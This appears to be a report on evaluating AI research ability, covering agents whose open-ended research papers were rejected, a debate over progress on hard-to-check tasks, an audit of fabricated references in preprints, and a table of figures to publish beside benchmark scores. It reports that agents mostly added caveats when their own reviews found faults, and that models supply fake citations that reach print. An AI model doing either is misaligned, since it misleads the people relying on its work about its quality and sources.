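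The main evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes from two experiments in which AI agents tried to answer the central questions of unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors, who reviewed the resulting papers, rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped those directions on the basis of poor or synthetic data. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, reports that when the agents' own automated reviews found faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. It also acknowledges that two papers are a very small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and that reviewers may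 prefer the approach they took themselves.

Other tests have found a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

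Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. Todd cites a test that compares the scores models and experts give to more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but thinks they are probably still improving fast.

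Both positions may be true, since models could be improving quickly at legal work but even faster at mathematics. There is good evidence of a gap but much weaker evidence that it is growing, because two rejected papers show only how agents performed at one point in time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the same open-ended tasks with each new generation of models, which would show whether the gap is widening.

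Checking whether a cited paper exists is usually easy, and far easier than judging whether a research direction is promising. A benchmark could count fake references automatically, and a developer could penalise them in training. Answer-only tests miss fake references because their designers chose to grade only the answer, so this gap should be easier to close than the one Kapoor and colleagues describe. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim beside it is harder and closer to the open-ended problem.

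### Fake references in published papers

The number of fake references matters outside model testing because they reach readers who never used the model. Yin's audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% to 0.39% of references were fabricated on arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law.

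Even these small shares can mean many fabricated references, because papers cite many sources. Papers in the PubMed Central sample averaged 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means about one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Across all four collections, the audit estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The data ended in August, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing to the end of the year.

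The audit estimates the rate of fabricated references by taking the share of titles that can't be matched to any known work and subtracting the share from before language models were in wide use, when such failures came from typing errors and obscure sources. It doesn't label individual references as fabricated. The estimate leaves out fabricated details attached to real titles, and real papers that don't support the claim they are cited for.

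Fabricated references were spread thinly over many papers, which makes them harder for editors to notice than if they were concentrated in a few. In the audit, 85.3% of the estimated fabrications in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references remained in the published versions.

It would be a mistake to take the rising total as evidence that models got worse. The number of fabricated references that reach print is roughly the product of four things:

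fabricated references in print = papers written with a model's help × references per paper taken from the model × fake share × share of fakes that authors miss

If the share of references that models fabricated had halved while three times as many authors used them in the same way, the total number of fake references would still have risen by half. The audit measures only the total. It found more fabrication in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which links the problem to AI use, but it doesn't identify which model an author used or how many fake references the author caught. Its data also end before the 2026 models in the matched pairs came out. To separate the effect of worse models from that of wider use, researchers would need papers whose authors disclosed which model supplied their references.

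### What to report beside a score

If evaluators publish only a score, readers have to guess at everything the grader did not check. Six more pieces of information would prevent the most common mistakes in interpreting the score.

| What to report | How to report it | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Average fakes per response, with a prompt that doesn't ask for references | Assuming that a lower fake share means fewer fakes for the reader |
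| Share | All fakes divided by all mentions, with both totals given | Concluding that a model recalls papers less well when it only cites more of them |
| Abstention | Right, wrong and unanswered questions, each as a share of all questions | Mistaking a greater willingness to answer for worse knowledge, or silence for accuracy |
| Tool access | Separate results with and without search | Expecting a model without search to do as well as one that has it |
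| Trace length | Average tokens and the reasoning setting, with separate counts for the trace and the final answer | Attributing to a new generation what comes from longer reasoning |
| Question level | Separate results for general, specialist and research-level questions | Expecting a low fabrication rate on essay topics to hold for open problems |

Tool access can change which model scores higher. On HLE, V4-Pro scores slightly higher than K2.6 without tools but nearly six points lower with them.

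Reporting these figures need not take much work. The evaluator can measure response length and abstentions from output it already has, and can check a sample of the references instead of all of them. For a fake share of about 20%, a random sample of 400 references would give a margin of error of about four percentage points if the references were independent. Fake references cluster within responses, so it is better to sample a few from each of many responses. The evaluator should also check some of the verdicts by hand and publish the checker's error rate, since even a low error rate could account for a small increase like the one in the larger Qwen pair.
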